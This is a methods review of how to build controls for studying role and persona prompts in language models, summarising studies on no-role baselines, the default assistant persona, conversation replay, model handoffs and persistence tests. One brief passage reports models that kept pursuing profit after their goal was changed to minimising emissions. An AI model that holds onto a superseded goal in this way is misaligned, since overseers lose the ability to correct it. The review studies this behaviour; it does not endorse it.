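| Random or mismatched role of equal length | Task, topic, partner, and the length and format of the instruction | The role's content and how well it fits the task |

Leaving out the system prompt is the simplest control but also the crudest, because a role instruction adds length, formality and a system message as well as a role. Some chat formats insert a standard system message when the experimenter supplies none, so it helps to check what text the model receives.

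Giving a model a title without stating its duties still partly specifies its role. Training data contain a great deal about judges and reviewers, so a model called a judge can infer the duties.

In a random-role control, the experimenter might give the proposer a tour guide's instruction. If the model's hedging changes as much as it does under the critic's instruction, the critic's job is probably not the cause. A *shuffled* role is a stricter test, in which the experimenter gives the instructions under study to the wrong members of the team.

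Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a model's activations. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) computed a vector for each of six occupations by recording the activations under the occupation's prompt and subtracting those for the same question under the default prompt. Adding this vector while the model writes might assign the occupation or merely disturb the model, so they also added a random vector of the same size for comparison. This method defines a role as whatever its prompt changes relative to the default, so the result depends on the default as much as on the role.

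### Debaters without a side

Ko and Geiping tested whether models ended their debates in different regions only because they had sides to defend. They gave both copies of a model the generic role of discussant, with no position to support or oppose, and started them from the same opening as the others. Conversations from different models still diverged.

The evidence for this is largely visual. Ko and Geiping plotted the discussants' messages on a two-dimensional map and described the pattern as qualitatively the same as in the debates, but gave no separation score. Such a map tends to exaggerate separation, because its two axes are the directions in which the self-play messages vary most. For the ordinary debates, they calculated the ratio of the variance between models to the variance within each model. This ratio was above 5 for every model on the map, but in all 384 dimensions it ranged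 from 0.51 to 4.10 and was below 1 for five of the eight models. The discussants' regions may therefore overlap much more than they appear to on the map.

The discussants also settled on different stances. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint. Neither had been assigned a position to defend, so that can't explain the difference. Nor did the models simply drift towards the extremes, as they might have if each copy kept reinforcing the other's opinion.

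These levels could help explain the debate results. When GPT opposed a proposal in mixed-play, it became more supportive over the conversation. Its partner may have persuaded it, or it may have been returning to its default stance. Comparing its final stance with its stance as a discussant could help distinguish these explanations, but discussants spoke only to copies of themselves, so the comparison changes both the role and the partner. The study tested every combination of role and partner type except discussants in mixed-play.

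"Discussant" is also a light role. A model asked to discuss the death penalty has reason to give an opinion, while the same model with no label might only list arguments.

### Random and shuffled roles

The study of roles derived from earlier teamwork includes the most varied set of controls. Liu and colleagues compared teams with the derived roles (researcher, analyst and verifier) to teams with no roles, with human-written roles (planner, solver and verifier), with random roles and with shuffled versions of the derived ones. The table shows the percentage of questions that each team answered exactly right on three sets of 200 questions, using the simpler of the system's two versions for the derived roles:

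| Roles | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | 31.5 | 49.0 | 30.0 |
| None | 20.0 | 38.0 | 33.5 |
| Human-written | 13.0 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| Random | 16.5 | 36.0 | 34.5 |
| Derived, shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 | 33.5 |

On MuSiQue, the team with derived roles scored 18.5 points higher than the team with human-written roles. Compared with the team without roles, the derived roles scored 11.5 points higher and the human-written ones 7 points lower. Without this control, readers would have credited the derived roles with the whole 18.5-point difference.

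The random roles did slightly worse than no roles on the first two question sets, so just having a role instruction doesn't seem to help.

The shuffled-role condition tests whether the derived instructions are useful regardless of who receives them. On MuSiQue they clearly are not, because shuffling produced the worst score in the table. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the shuffled team still scored 4.3 points above the team with no roles, so the instructions may have some value even when mismatched.

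The size of the fall on MuSiQue is puzzling, because the same version of the system still averaged 29.2 per cent when Liu and colleagues moved the roles between agents and speaking positions in their rotation experiment. Giving a role to a different agent therefore lowers performance only slightly, so the shuffled condition must have broken something else, perhaps the pairing between each instruction and the marker that identifies the role to the model.

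A larger problem is that the teams may differ in more than their roles. In a separate comparison on MuSiQue, Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the system for the same number of steps, with and without derived roles and with and without a method that rewards individual turns. With turn rewards, the system scored 30.0 per cent with derived roles and 26.5 without them. Without turn rewards, it scored 29.5 and 29.0. Both versions without derived roles scored well above the no-role team in the main comparison, which scored 20.0 per cent. Training probably accounts for most of the 11.5-point advantage in the main comparison, and the roles themselves may add between 0.5 and 3.5 points. A no-role control isolates the effect of the role only if both teams have had the same training.

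On HotpotQA, where the agents had to search all of Wikipedia, every control scored higher than the derived roles, and the random roles scored highest. With 200 questions, each score has a margin of error of more than six points, so this order is weak evidence of real differences. The scores also measure only accuracy, and a random role could make a model hedge more without changing its accuracy.

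### A title without duties

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a list of duties adds to a role title. Eight models played senior officials who had to use material prepared by others. In one condition the prompt gave only the title and the task, and the other added a short list of duties.

As programme chair of a scientific conference, a model decided whether to accept a paper. It had the paper, four reviews, the authors' reply and a recommendation from an area chair, played by the same model. In the main test, three vague reviews argued against the decision that the conference had really made, and one detailed review argued for it. In a control test, three detailed reviews supported the real decision and one vague review opposed it. As chair of a parliamentary committee, the model wrote a report from witnesses' evidence, in which two claims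 each carried two stated limitations. As judge, it ruled on a case in which one lawyer had misstated a fact that the record gave correctly. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

| | Title only | Title and duties |
|---|---|---|
| Programme chair follows the vague majority | 48% | 28% |
| Programme chair follows the detailed majority | 99% | 91% |
| Committee chair cites a claim without either limitation | 47% | 33% |
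| Judge corrects the lawyer's false statement | 9% | 25% |

The duties changed behaviour in every row. However, they included an instruction for the programme chair to override a recommendation that merely counted votes, which nearly describes the behaviour being tested. The second row suggests that part of the effect was that models became more willing to overrule any majority, though this varied by model. The three GPT-5.6 models became 10 to 15 points less likely to follow the detailed majority. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B almost always followed it under both prompts, but still became much less likely to follow the vague majority.

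Xie and colleagues also had the models decide from the paper without any reviews. Given only the title, the models disagreed with the conference's real decision on 31 per cent of papers. They would have sided with the vague majority about that often without reading the reviews, so the reviews account for only 17 of the 48 percentage points.

The prompt with only a title left more room for differences between models. Claude Opus 5 followed the vague majority on 20 per cent of papers and GLM-5.3 on 71 per cent. With duties, the eight models ranged only from 19 to 36 per cent. This fits the idea of situational strength. The pattern didn't hold for the committee reports, where the rate of lost limitations ranged from 20 to 65 per cent with the title and from 20 to 61 per cent with duties. (Those rates depend heavily on who reads the reports. On one sample, three human annotators put the loss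 at anywhere from 14 to 85 per cent, so the comparison between prompts is safer than the levels.)

Every model had a title, so none of this shows what the title itself contributes. To test that, researchers would need to give a model the same case file and ask for a decision without naming any office.

### Is a bare question neutral?

A no-role control used as the baseline for a role's effect is often assumed to be neutral, or at least typical of the model's behavior elsewhere. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, using more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. Five models answered each question in five framings. The neutral framing contained only the question. The other four added two lines saying that the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and asking it to choose as part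 of that task. These four framings assign a task rather than a role, but the neutral one is the kind of bare question that many no-role controls use.

One experiment compared 15 countries on matters such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. On the subjective questions, all five models leaned further towards richer countries, those of the Global North, in the neutral framing than in their own average across framings. They leaned further towards the Global South in the video blog. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average gap in rank between the two groups of countries was:

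| Framing | Gap in favour of the Global North |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 places |
| News article | 2.61 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 |
| Video blog | 0.67 |

A researcher who asked only the bare question would have reported the largest of the five biases. Rewording the added lines changed the gap by at most a third of a place, so wording doesn't explain the differences. But the neutral and news framings gave nearly the same result here, while the video blog framing differed.

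The other experiment used 50 outcomes, such as receiving a million dollars, averting one death in South Asia or an AI system gaining control of computer chips. The broad order of preference was much the same in every framing, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but individual outcomes moved. The published figures give the average shift in rank between each pair of framings. Averaging these for each framing shows how far it lies from the other four:

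| Framing | Average distance from the others |
|---|---|
| Reddit post | 3.0 places out of 50 |
| Neutral | 2.7 |
| School essay | 2.3 |
| Video blog | 2.3 |
| News article | 2.3 |

The neutral framing is the second furthest from the rest, whereas a midpoint should be the closest. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that it is a distinct set of judgements and not an average. The differences in the table are modest, though, and the neutral framing may stand apart just because it is the only one that isn't a writing task.

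The researchers also fitted a number μ to each outcome, higher for outcomes the model chose more often, with "no change" fixed at zero. The exchange rate between outcomes A and B is then:

exchange rate = |μ(A) / μ(B)|

For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five framings was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure is the average of the five models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

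Some of this shift would appear even if framing had no effect, because the largest of five imprecise estimates always exceeds the smallest. The checks for rewording and random variation covered only the country rankings. Ratios are also sensitive when an outcome's value is close to zero. A move from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the outcome's exchange rate with everything else, although its value has hardly changed. The shift also depends on the set-up, since Qwen's median fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it had to answer without reasoning first. The changes in rank are therefore better evidence that framing matters than the exchange rates are.

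In the reasoning they wrote before choosing, models hedged and equivocated more under the neutral framing than under any other. This is the most relevant finding for a study of hedging. If model A hedges less as a proposer than when answering a bare question, the proposer role may have made it more confident, or any concrete task might have had the same effect.

### Do model rankings survive a change of framing?

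A no-role control could still be useful for comparing models if the models ranked in the same order under every framing. Trhlik and colleagues explored this by having nine models each write 2,500 texts on 100 topics across the same five framings. Automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits, and the researchers ranked the models on each.

Agreement between the five rankings ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise, as measured by Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. The ranking from the neutral framing would therefore predict the others well for surprise but poorly for fear.

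The researchers also divided the variation in average scores among the models, the framings and the interaction of the two. Averaged over the 11 traits, models and framings each accounted for about 40 per cent and the interaction for 19.8 per cent. For anger, the interaction reached 41 per cent. These shares include some sampling error because the calculation used one average for each model in each framing, which left no separate error term. The differences were also small in absolute terms, with a median of 0.3 percentage points, so a reader may not notice a change in rank.

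### The assistant as a default role

When nobody assigns a role, a chat model normally plays the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located this default among other roles in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, from editor to ghost, had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role, and averaged the model's activations for each role. For the default, they asked the same questions with no system prompt and with four prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

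They then looked for the direction in which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or dramatic characters, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. On a scale where the two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from the reviewer end. On the next nine directions, the default was much closer to the middle.

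The default assistant is therefore near the edge of the range of roles and close to some roles that experimenters like to assign. If telling a model to act as a reviewer changes little, the instruction may be weak, or the assistant may already behave much like a reviewer. The default's exact position depends on the list of roles, which a language model helped write and which includes many imaginary creatures.

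The assistant may derive from human roles. Lu and colleagues took two models that had not been post-trained and pushed their activations towards the assistant end. The models then more often completed sentences about their job with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant. Post-training seems to build on characters a model already learned from text.

Assigning a role doesn't necessarily replace a model's default assistant persona. Qwen, prompted to act as an economist, still named its developer, Alibaba, when asked where it came from. The role condition may therefore retain much of the persona present in the control.

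The default also changes during a conversation. Lu and colleagues gave the three models no system prompt and had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing tasks, the models' activations stayed near the assistant end. In conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the activations moved well away from it. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell. A control of short factual questions therefore can't serve as the baseline for a long, emotional conversation. The control needs the same topic, length and partner as the role condition.

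### Interpreting a difference from the default

The default also differs between models. In the work of Lu and colleagues, the traits closest to it included calm and methodical for Gemma, pensive and meticulous for Qwen, and patient and diplomatic for Llama. This affects how one should read the size of a role's effect. Suppose these are the rates of hedging:

| | No role | Critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
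| Model A | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Model B | 40% | 50% | +10 points |

The critic's instruction changes A's behavior three times as much as B's, yet the two models behave identically as critics. The whole difference comes from their levels with no assigned role, so someone who reads only the last column might wrongly call A more responsive to roles. It is safer to report the levels with and without the role alongside the change.

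A control with no assigned role can show whether an instruction moves a model away from its default, in which direction and by how much, for a particular task and conversation partner. It can't show how the model behaves without any role, because post-training has already given it one and the bare question adds its own framing. Using more than one control helps to show how much the result depends on the choice of control. If a model hedges more as a critic than in each of three controls (no system prompt, a discussant role, and an unrelated role of the same length), the critic's job is a likely cause. If it hedges more than in one control but less than in another, there is no single baseline for saying that it hedges "more than usual".

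Models may also rarely run without an assigned role in practice. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,309 system prompts from commercial products and user-built chatbots, over 90 per cent of which contained instructions about role or identity. A model's behaviour with no role helps to explain how it behaves as a critic, but a team choosing a critic still needs to test it in that role.

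## Changing only the role or only the model at a fixed point in a conversation

A control with no role usually requires a second conversation, and the two soon diverge. Suppose a team runs model A once as critic and once with no role, starting from the same plan. By the tenth turn, the critic's partner has written several messages defending the plan, while the other partner has been adding details to it. If A's tenth replies differ, the cause may be the critic's instruction or the different messages that both speakers have written since the start.

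For a more exact comparison, the experimenter copies a conversation up to a chosen turn, changes either the role instruction or the model, and regenerates the next reply. The topic, partner and earlier messages are the same for both replies, so they can't explain a difference between the two.

Researchers can return a chat model to the same point in a conversation by sending it the same text again, and then change only the role or only the model. A person would remember their first answer, so psychologists can only put different people in the same situation and rely on averages.

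If the model also uses tools, the experimenter has to restore the tools and files as well as the text, and mistakes in doing so can go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states tested. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when the failure rate was 5 per cent, and in 20 when it was 20 per cent, because the snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. The experimenter therefore has to compare restored copies with the original run as well as with one another.

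### Adherence and efficacy

The story simulation ANIMASK applies this design to personas by having the same model make each of 3,846 choices with and without the character's persona. A judge labelled the choices as yield, hold, press (pursue a goal in ordinary ways, such as asking or negotiating), oppose or cross a line. For each choice, the judge also named the label that the persona called for, and added a neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it too.

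The analysis uses two measures. *Adherence* is the share of choices in which the character's action had a label that the persona supported. *Efficacy* is the share in which the action had such a label and the same model without the persona produced a different one.

In one story, two restorers called Caspar and Nell have finished a job in a manor and want to be paid. The owner orders them into separate rooms. According to the judge, Caspar's persona called for opposing her, because he values solidarity with a companion in danger. GPT-5.5, playing Caspar, refused to leave Nell, and the judge labelled this "oppose". Without the persona, GPT-5.5 had Caspar walk towards the room as directed while looking for exits, which the judge labelled "press". The choice therefore counts towards both adherence and efficacy. (The second label is debatable, since the judge's instructions put complying under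 pressure under "yield", but either label differs from "oppose".)

Had Caspar refused in both versions, the choice would have counted towards adherence but not efficacy. Had he walked to the room in both, it would have counted towards neither, and the model's default would have prevailed over the persona. The shares of GPT-5.5's choices in each group were:

| | Action fits the persona | Action doesn't fit the persona |
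|---|---|---|
| Same label without the persona | 69% | 6% |
| Different label without the persona | 17% | 8% |

Adherence is the sum of the left column, 86 per cent, and efficacy is the lower left cell, 17 per cent. These shares, like the other results by model, cover only characters who passed the interviews about their personas, which leaves 2,824 of the 3,846 choices. The results for all six models were:

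| | Fits the persona (adherence) | Fits with the persona removed | Difference | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 12 points | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 10 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 2 | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 12 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 8 | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 10 | 16% |

The 95 per cent interval for Gemini's efficacy runs from 5 to 9 per cent, and no other model's interval goes below 12 per cent.

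### When two replies differ by chance

A model can reply differently to the same text each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues generated each action once, at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words). They argue that this variation doesn't affect their broad labels, since two differently worded refusals both count as "oppose". But if a model might take either of two actions, its label can change from one run to the next.

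Suppose a model opposes in 20 per cent of its replies and presses in the other 80 per cent, with or without the persona, and that the persona supports only opposing. The persona then has no effect. But if the experimenter draws one reply with the persona and one without, the first will be "oppose" and the second "press" in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of cases. That would give an efficacy of 16 per cent, the same as for three of the six models.

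Chance would produce a pattern and its opposite equally often, which gives a way to correct for it. *McNemar's test* looks only at the pairs in which the two results differ and checks whether one direction is more common. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes such an experiment. A language model rewrote single messages that people had sent to an AI assistant during a game, while the earlier conversation, the state of the game and the assistant stayed the same. The researchers then checked whether the assistant's next turn changed in the predicted way. The effects recurred with four assistant models.

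The same reasoning applies to the personas. On about 17 per cent of GPT-5.5's choices, the action fitted the persona only when the persona was present, and on about 5 per cent it fitted only when the persona was absent. Chance can't easily explain such an uneven split. For Gemini the figures are about 7 and 5 per cent, so there is little sign that its personas made its actions fit them better. The table's difference column gives the net result, which random variation between draws doesn't inflate. By this measure, the personas added between 2 and 12 percentage points, less than efficacy suggests.

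This correction works only for averages. To find out whether the persona changed one particular choice, such as Caspar's, an experimenter has to draw both versions many times. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for finding the step at which an AI agent went wrong, uses five draws of each:

effect = average outcome after the changed step − average outcome after the original step, replayed

The second term is a placebo that repeats the original step and lets the agent continue afresh, instead of relying on the recorded outcome. This matters because people usually investigate a conversation when its outcome was striking, and that outcome may have been an unlucky draw. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) likewise treats redrawing an unchanged step as the foundation for judging any other change. Five draws give only a rough estimate, though. If the true rate is 20 per cent in both versions, the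 standard error of the difference is 25 percentage points with five draws per version and just under 6 with a hundred.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced one of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", sent the recorded user messages again and scored the final answer. They reran 60 of the interventions with the largest effects at temperature 0, and only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Some of the 60 probably looked large only by chance and so didn't recur. Shah also explains that companies process many users' requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change a reply.

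A model's answer may also change after any edit to its input, whatever the edit means. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed on 14.9 per cent of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed on 14.1 per cent. Without this comparison, the 14.9 per cent would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

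ANIMASK has no control equivalent to the reworded sentence. Its personas can run to well over a thousand words, so removing one also shortens the text considerably. Substituting another character's persona of similar length would control for this. Li and colleagues did control for length when they replaced all of a model's earlier replies. Replacing each reply with a single "Acknowledged" raised scores by 6.9 points, and repeating the word to match the original length raised them by 6.8, so the shorter conversation did not cause the increase.

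### Is the model more cautious than the persona?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go, because it held back on about one in six choices. But without the persona, the model also took a more forceful action than the persona called for on one in ten choices, so it was more cautious than the persona only on balance.

Part of this imbalance comes from the scale. If a persona calls for crossing a line, the top step, the model can only miss on the mild side. If it calls for yielding, the model can only miss on the forceful side. Pooled over the six models, the personas called for the top two steps three times as often as for the bottom two:

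| Persona calls for | Share of choices | Model matches it with the persona | Model matches it without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
| Hold | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross a line | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

Without the persona, the models matched calls to cross a line as often as calls to hold, and more often than calls to yield. If caution were the main reason for mismatches, calls to yield should have been the easiest to match.

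If there is a ceiling, characters should also fall short even when the persona is present, but the support for this is weak. Characters fell short 20 per cent of the time when the persona called for crossing a line, but overshot 33 per cent of the time when it called for yielding. When the published rates are weighted by how often each call occurred, actions were more forceful than the persona called for on about 10 per cent of choices and milder on about 7 per cent.

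The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the models' defaults are milder than these particular characters. In five of the six models, the persona made actions more forceful by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 steps. It made the most difference where it called for opposing someone or going beyond accepted limits. The shift toward more forceful actions looks like a shared tendency, because it was similar in five models from different companies. But Zhang and colleagues chose stories whose characters have conflicting goals, and the same defaults might have looked bold next to meeker characters.

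The way they removed the persona may also have contributed, because they took out the character's relationships and stated motivation along with its personality. A character with less reason to push will probably push less, whatever the model's temperament.

### What stays behind when the persona is removed

Removing a persona at one turn leaves the character's earlier words and actions in the conversation. Caspar had acted as a loyal companion for twelve rounds before the owner's order, and GPT-5.5 could read all of them. If the model infers the persona from those rounds, the experiment will underestimate the persona's effect.

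Earlier turns can keep an instruction in effect after it has been removed. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models act as simulated traders and invest for profit for 15 steps. They then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions, but left the earlier steps in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before answering. Gemini's low efficacy in the stories could therefore mean that its personas had little effect, or that its characters' earlier actions kept the persona in effect. The second explanation would require the newer Gemini model to behave differently from the one in the trading experiment.

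Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two effects. Changing the text at a fixed point measures its *direct effect* on the next action, given everything that has happened. The *total effect* also includes the text's influence on everything before that point, so measuring it means starting again from earlier. Zhang and colleagues did this only with GPT-5.5, by running all 40 stories without personas. The stories still departed from the human continuations in the same direction, and their plots progressed even less, so the personas can't have caused the drift.

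Efficacy may be higher or lower than the true rate at which the persona changed an action. Reusing a history hides some of the persona's influence, which lowers efficacy, but random variation between draws raises it. The researchers treat efficacy as a lower limit, which would be right if the reused history were the only source of error.

Labelling errors can also raise efficacy, because a judge that labels two similar actions differently records a change where there was none. Three members of the team checked samples of the judge's labels. The judge agreed with their majority fairly well on the characters' actions (a kappa of 0.71 with the persona and 0.66 without) and less well on what the persona called for (0.54). The three people agreed with one another even less (0.43 to 0.51), so these labels are hard for anyone to assign. On 150 choices where they had labelled both actions, efficacy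 was 18 per cent by the human majority's labels and 25 per cent by the judge's. The sample contained extra disagreements, so neither figure is the overall rate, but the gap suggests that the judge finds too many changes.

The same model also played every main character in a story, as in self-play, so the owner who ordered Caspar away was GPT-5.5 too. This doesn't bias the comparison between Caspar with and without his persona, since both face the same order. But it makes the six models hard to compare, because each helped create the situations it was tested in. GPT-5.5's characters crossed a line on 64 per cent of the occasions when their personas called for it, and the other models' characters did so on 79 to 87 per cent. But such occasions made up 11 per cent of the choices in GPT-5.5's stories and 25 per cent in Gemini's. GPT-5.5 may be more restrained, or its stories may have contained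 harder cases. To find out, one would have to give all six models the same history and have each write the next action.

### Handing the last turn to another model

Changing the model at a fixed point splits the difference between two whole sessions into two parts. In this invented example, A and B each continue a history that A wrote and one that B wrote, and the figures are their rates of hedging:

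| | History written by A | History written by B |
|---|---|---|
| A writes the next reply | 20% | 30% |
| B writes the next reply | 40% | 50% |

In ordinary sessions, each model would continue only its own history, and B would hedge 30 points more than A. When both continue the same history, B hedges 20 points more than A, whichever history is used. The other 10 points come from the difference between their histories.

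Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) filled in a table of this kind for nine models in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. One model wrote every reply but the last, and either the same model or another wrote the last one. The 81 combinations include 72 switches and nine cases in which a model continued its own conversation. The researchers ran each combination on 200 conversations from each of two tests, at temperature 0.

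In one test, CoQA, the model answers ten questions in a row about a passage. Only the last answer counted, and the score, from 0 to 100, measured how many words it shared with the reference answers. In the other, Multi-IF, the user adds new requirements over three turns, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A conversation succeeds only if it meets all of them. For each conversation, the researchers calculated:

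switch effect = score when A starts and B finishes − score when B writes everything

They then averaged this over the 200 conversations and estimated its uncertainty by repeating the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of them. They compared each conversation with itself (a *paired* analysis), so differences in difficulty between conversations cancel out.

On CoQA, 16 of the 72 switches had an effect distinguishable from zero at the 95 per cent level, and the average effects ranged from −4.5 to +4.2 points. On Multi-IF, 18 switches had a distinguishable effect, with effects from −7.6 to +13.1 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about four such results in 72. The order of the models also mattered. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 4.5 points on CoQA when it took over from GPT-5 nano, while GPT-5 nano gained 0.6 points when it took over from DeepSeek.

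The CoQA results are easier to interpret than the Multi-IF results. The Multi-IF score depends partly on how well the first model met the early requirements, so a weak model can gain from a switch without behaving any differently. GPT-5 nano gained between 6 and 13 points when it took over from each of the other eight models, and some of that gain may reflect their work. On CoQA, the passage stayed in view throughout and the earlier answers didn't count toward the score, so a change in the score has to come from the last reply. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that models sometimes stay consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking the passage again.

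The switch effect compares different histories for the same final model. To compare different models on the same history, one has to use the scores themselves. On CoQA, for example:

| Who wrote the first nine answers | DeepSeek V3.2 writes the last | Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes the last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model its own | 77.4 | 78.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.8 | 78.3 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.9 | 79.1 | 2.2 |
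| GPT-5 nano | 73.0 | 77.6 | 4.6 |

Claude and DeepSeek look almost equal in ordinary conversations, but Claude is 4.6 points ahead after GPT-5 nano's answers. Each score is uncertain by about five points, so the small gaps mean little by themselves. The paired analysis gives stronger evidence that DeepSeek's score falls after GPT-5 nano's answers.

Khraishi and colleagues also split the switch effects in the same way that the social relations model splits actor and partner effects:

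switch effect (A then B) = overall mean + influence of A's history + susceptibility of B + remainder

The two model terms together accounted for 70 per cent of the variation on CoQA and 74 per cent on Multi-IF. Part of this may be an artefact, because all eight switches to B use the same conversations by B as their baseline. If B happened to do badly in those, every switch to B looks beneficial and B appears highly susceptible. For the same reason, the 16 and 18 notable results aren't independent. Repeating the baseline conversations would help correct for this. Influence was more consistent between the two tests than susceptibility (correlations of about 0.6 and 0.2), although nine models are too few to be confident of that.

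### Habits that come with the history

Scores don't show whether the second model has taken on the first one's manner. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, measured this in agents that work through a series of linked tasks, such as buying several products within one budget. One model handled the first few tasks and another took over, with the full record in view, including the first model's written reasoning. For each habit, such as how often the reasoning mentions checking a result, they calculated:

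shift = (second model after the switch − second model on its own) / (first model on its own − second model on its own)

A value of 0 means the second model keeps its own habit, and 1 means it matches the first. In the shopping tasks, the larger of two Qwen models normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller one. After inheriting the smaller model's record, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model did both more often after inheriting the larger one's record. Removing the written reasoning from the record weakened the imitation, which suggests that the reasoning text itself caused much of the imitation.

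Performance followed the same pattern. Across the pairs of models and tasks, the change in the second model's success rate after a switch correlated at 0.93 with how much better or worse the first model did on its own than the second. When Choi and colleagues kept only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks, the correlation was still 0.91. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the second model's own success rate is subtracted from both quantities being compared, so any error in it shifts both in the same direction. The shift formula and the measure of pull toward the partner in the debates have the same weakness.

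An inherited record describes work as well as showing a style, and Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, separated the two. They switched models partway through programming tasks and always kept the edited files. In some runs the second model also received the full transcript, and in others it received none of it. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| First model, then second | With the transcript | Without it |
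|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.7 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then Sol | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The stronger model did better without the weaker one's transcript, and the weaker model did better with the stronger one's. The files were the same with or without the transcript, so the transcript must account for the difference. But it contains useful facts about the task as well as habits.

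If models imitate the conversation history they are given, a comparison at a fixed point will tend to understate how different they are. A team choosing between models A and B as critic could take conversations written by A, by B and by a third model, and have both candidates write the next reply to each several times. If A raises more objections than B after all three histories, the difference is probably not due to the history. The test covers only one reply, so it can't show how the conversation partner would react. In a live conversation, an extra objection may lead the partner to respond defensively or abandon the plan.

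## Persistence tests across neutral turns

Persistence tests measure how long a role's effect lasts by putting neutral turns between the role and the measurement. A comparison at a fixed point can't show this. Suppose a team has model A criticise plans for ten turns and then asks it for help with a train timetable. When the team presents another plan, A may still object to everything, or it may have returned to its usual manner.

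### The procedure

The experimenter gives the model a role for a set number of turns, say ten as critic, and then either ends the role or leaves it in force. The experimenter can end it by deleting the instruction from the system prompt or by adding a message that cancels it. These methods differ because the model still reads a cancelled instruction. Leaving the instruction in force tests whether it still affects the model's responses when the conversation doesn't call for the role.

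The user then sends neutral turns, which in a study of criticism might be requests to convert miles to kilometres. Requests for feedback or encouragement would not be neutral, because the first would call for criticism and the second would discourage it. The experimenter can check that the turns are neutral by running them in sessions without a role and seeing whether the rate of criticism changes.

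The last step is the *probe*, a fixed message that could elicit the behaviour, such as a short plan followed by "What do you think?" The probe and its answer become part of the conversation, so a second probe in the same session would partly measure the effect of the first. It is better to copy the conversation and probe each copy once, after a different number of neutral turns.

A full test has four arms:

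| Arm | What the model reads before the probe | What the arm measures |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate probe | The turns in the role | The effect at its full size |
| Delayed probe | The turns in the role, then neutral turns | How much is left |
| No role, same length | An equally long conversation without the role | What length and topic do by themselves |
| Fresh session | Nothing | The model's behaviour with an empty context |

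The *retention ratio* is the share of the original effect that remains after the neutral turns:

retention ratio = (delayed rate with role − delayed rate without role) / (immediate rate with role − immediate rate without role)

Suppose A objects to 70 per cent of plans immediately after its turns as critic and to 30 per cent after ten neutral turns. Without the role, it objects to 20 per cent at both points. The ratio is (30 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 0.2, so a fifth of the role's effect remains. Dividing 30 by 70 would give 0.43, which wrongly counts objections A would make anyway as an effect of the role. If the rate without the role had risen to 30 per cent by the later point, none of the effect would remain.

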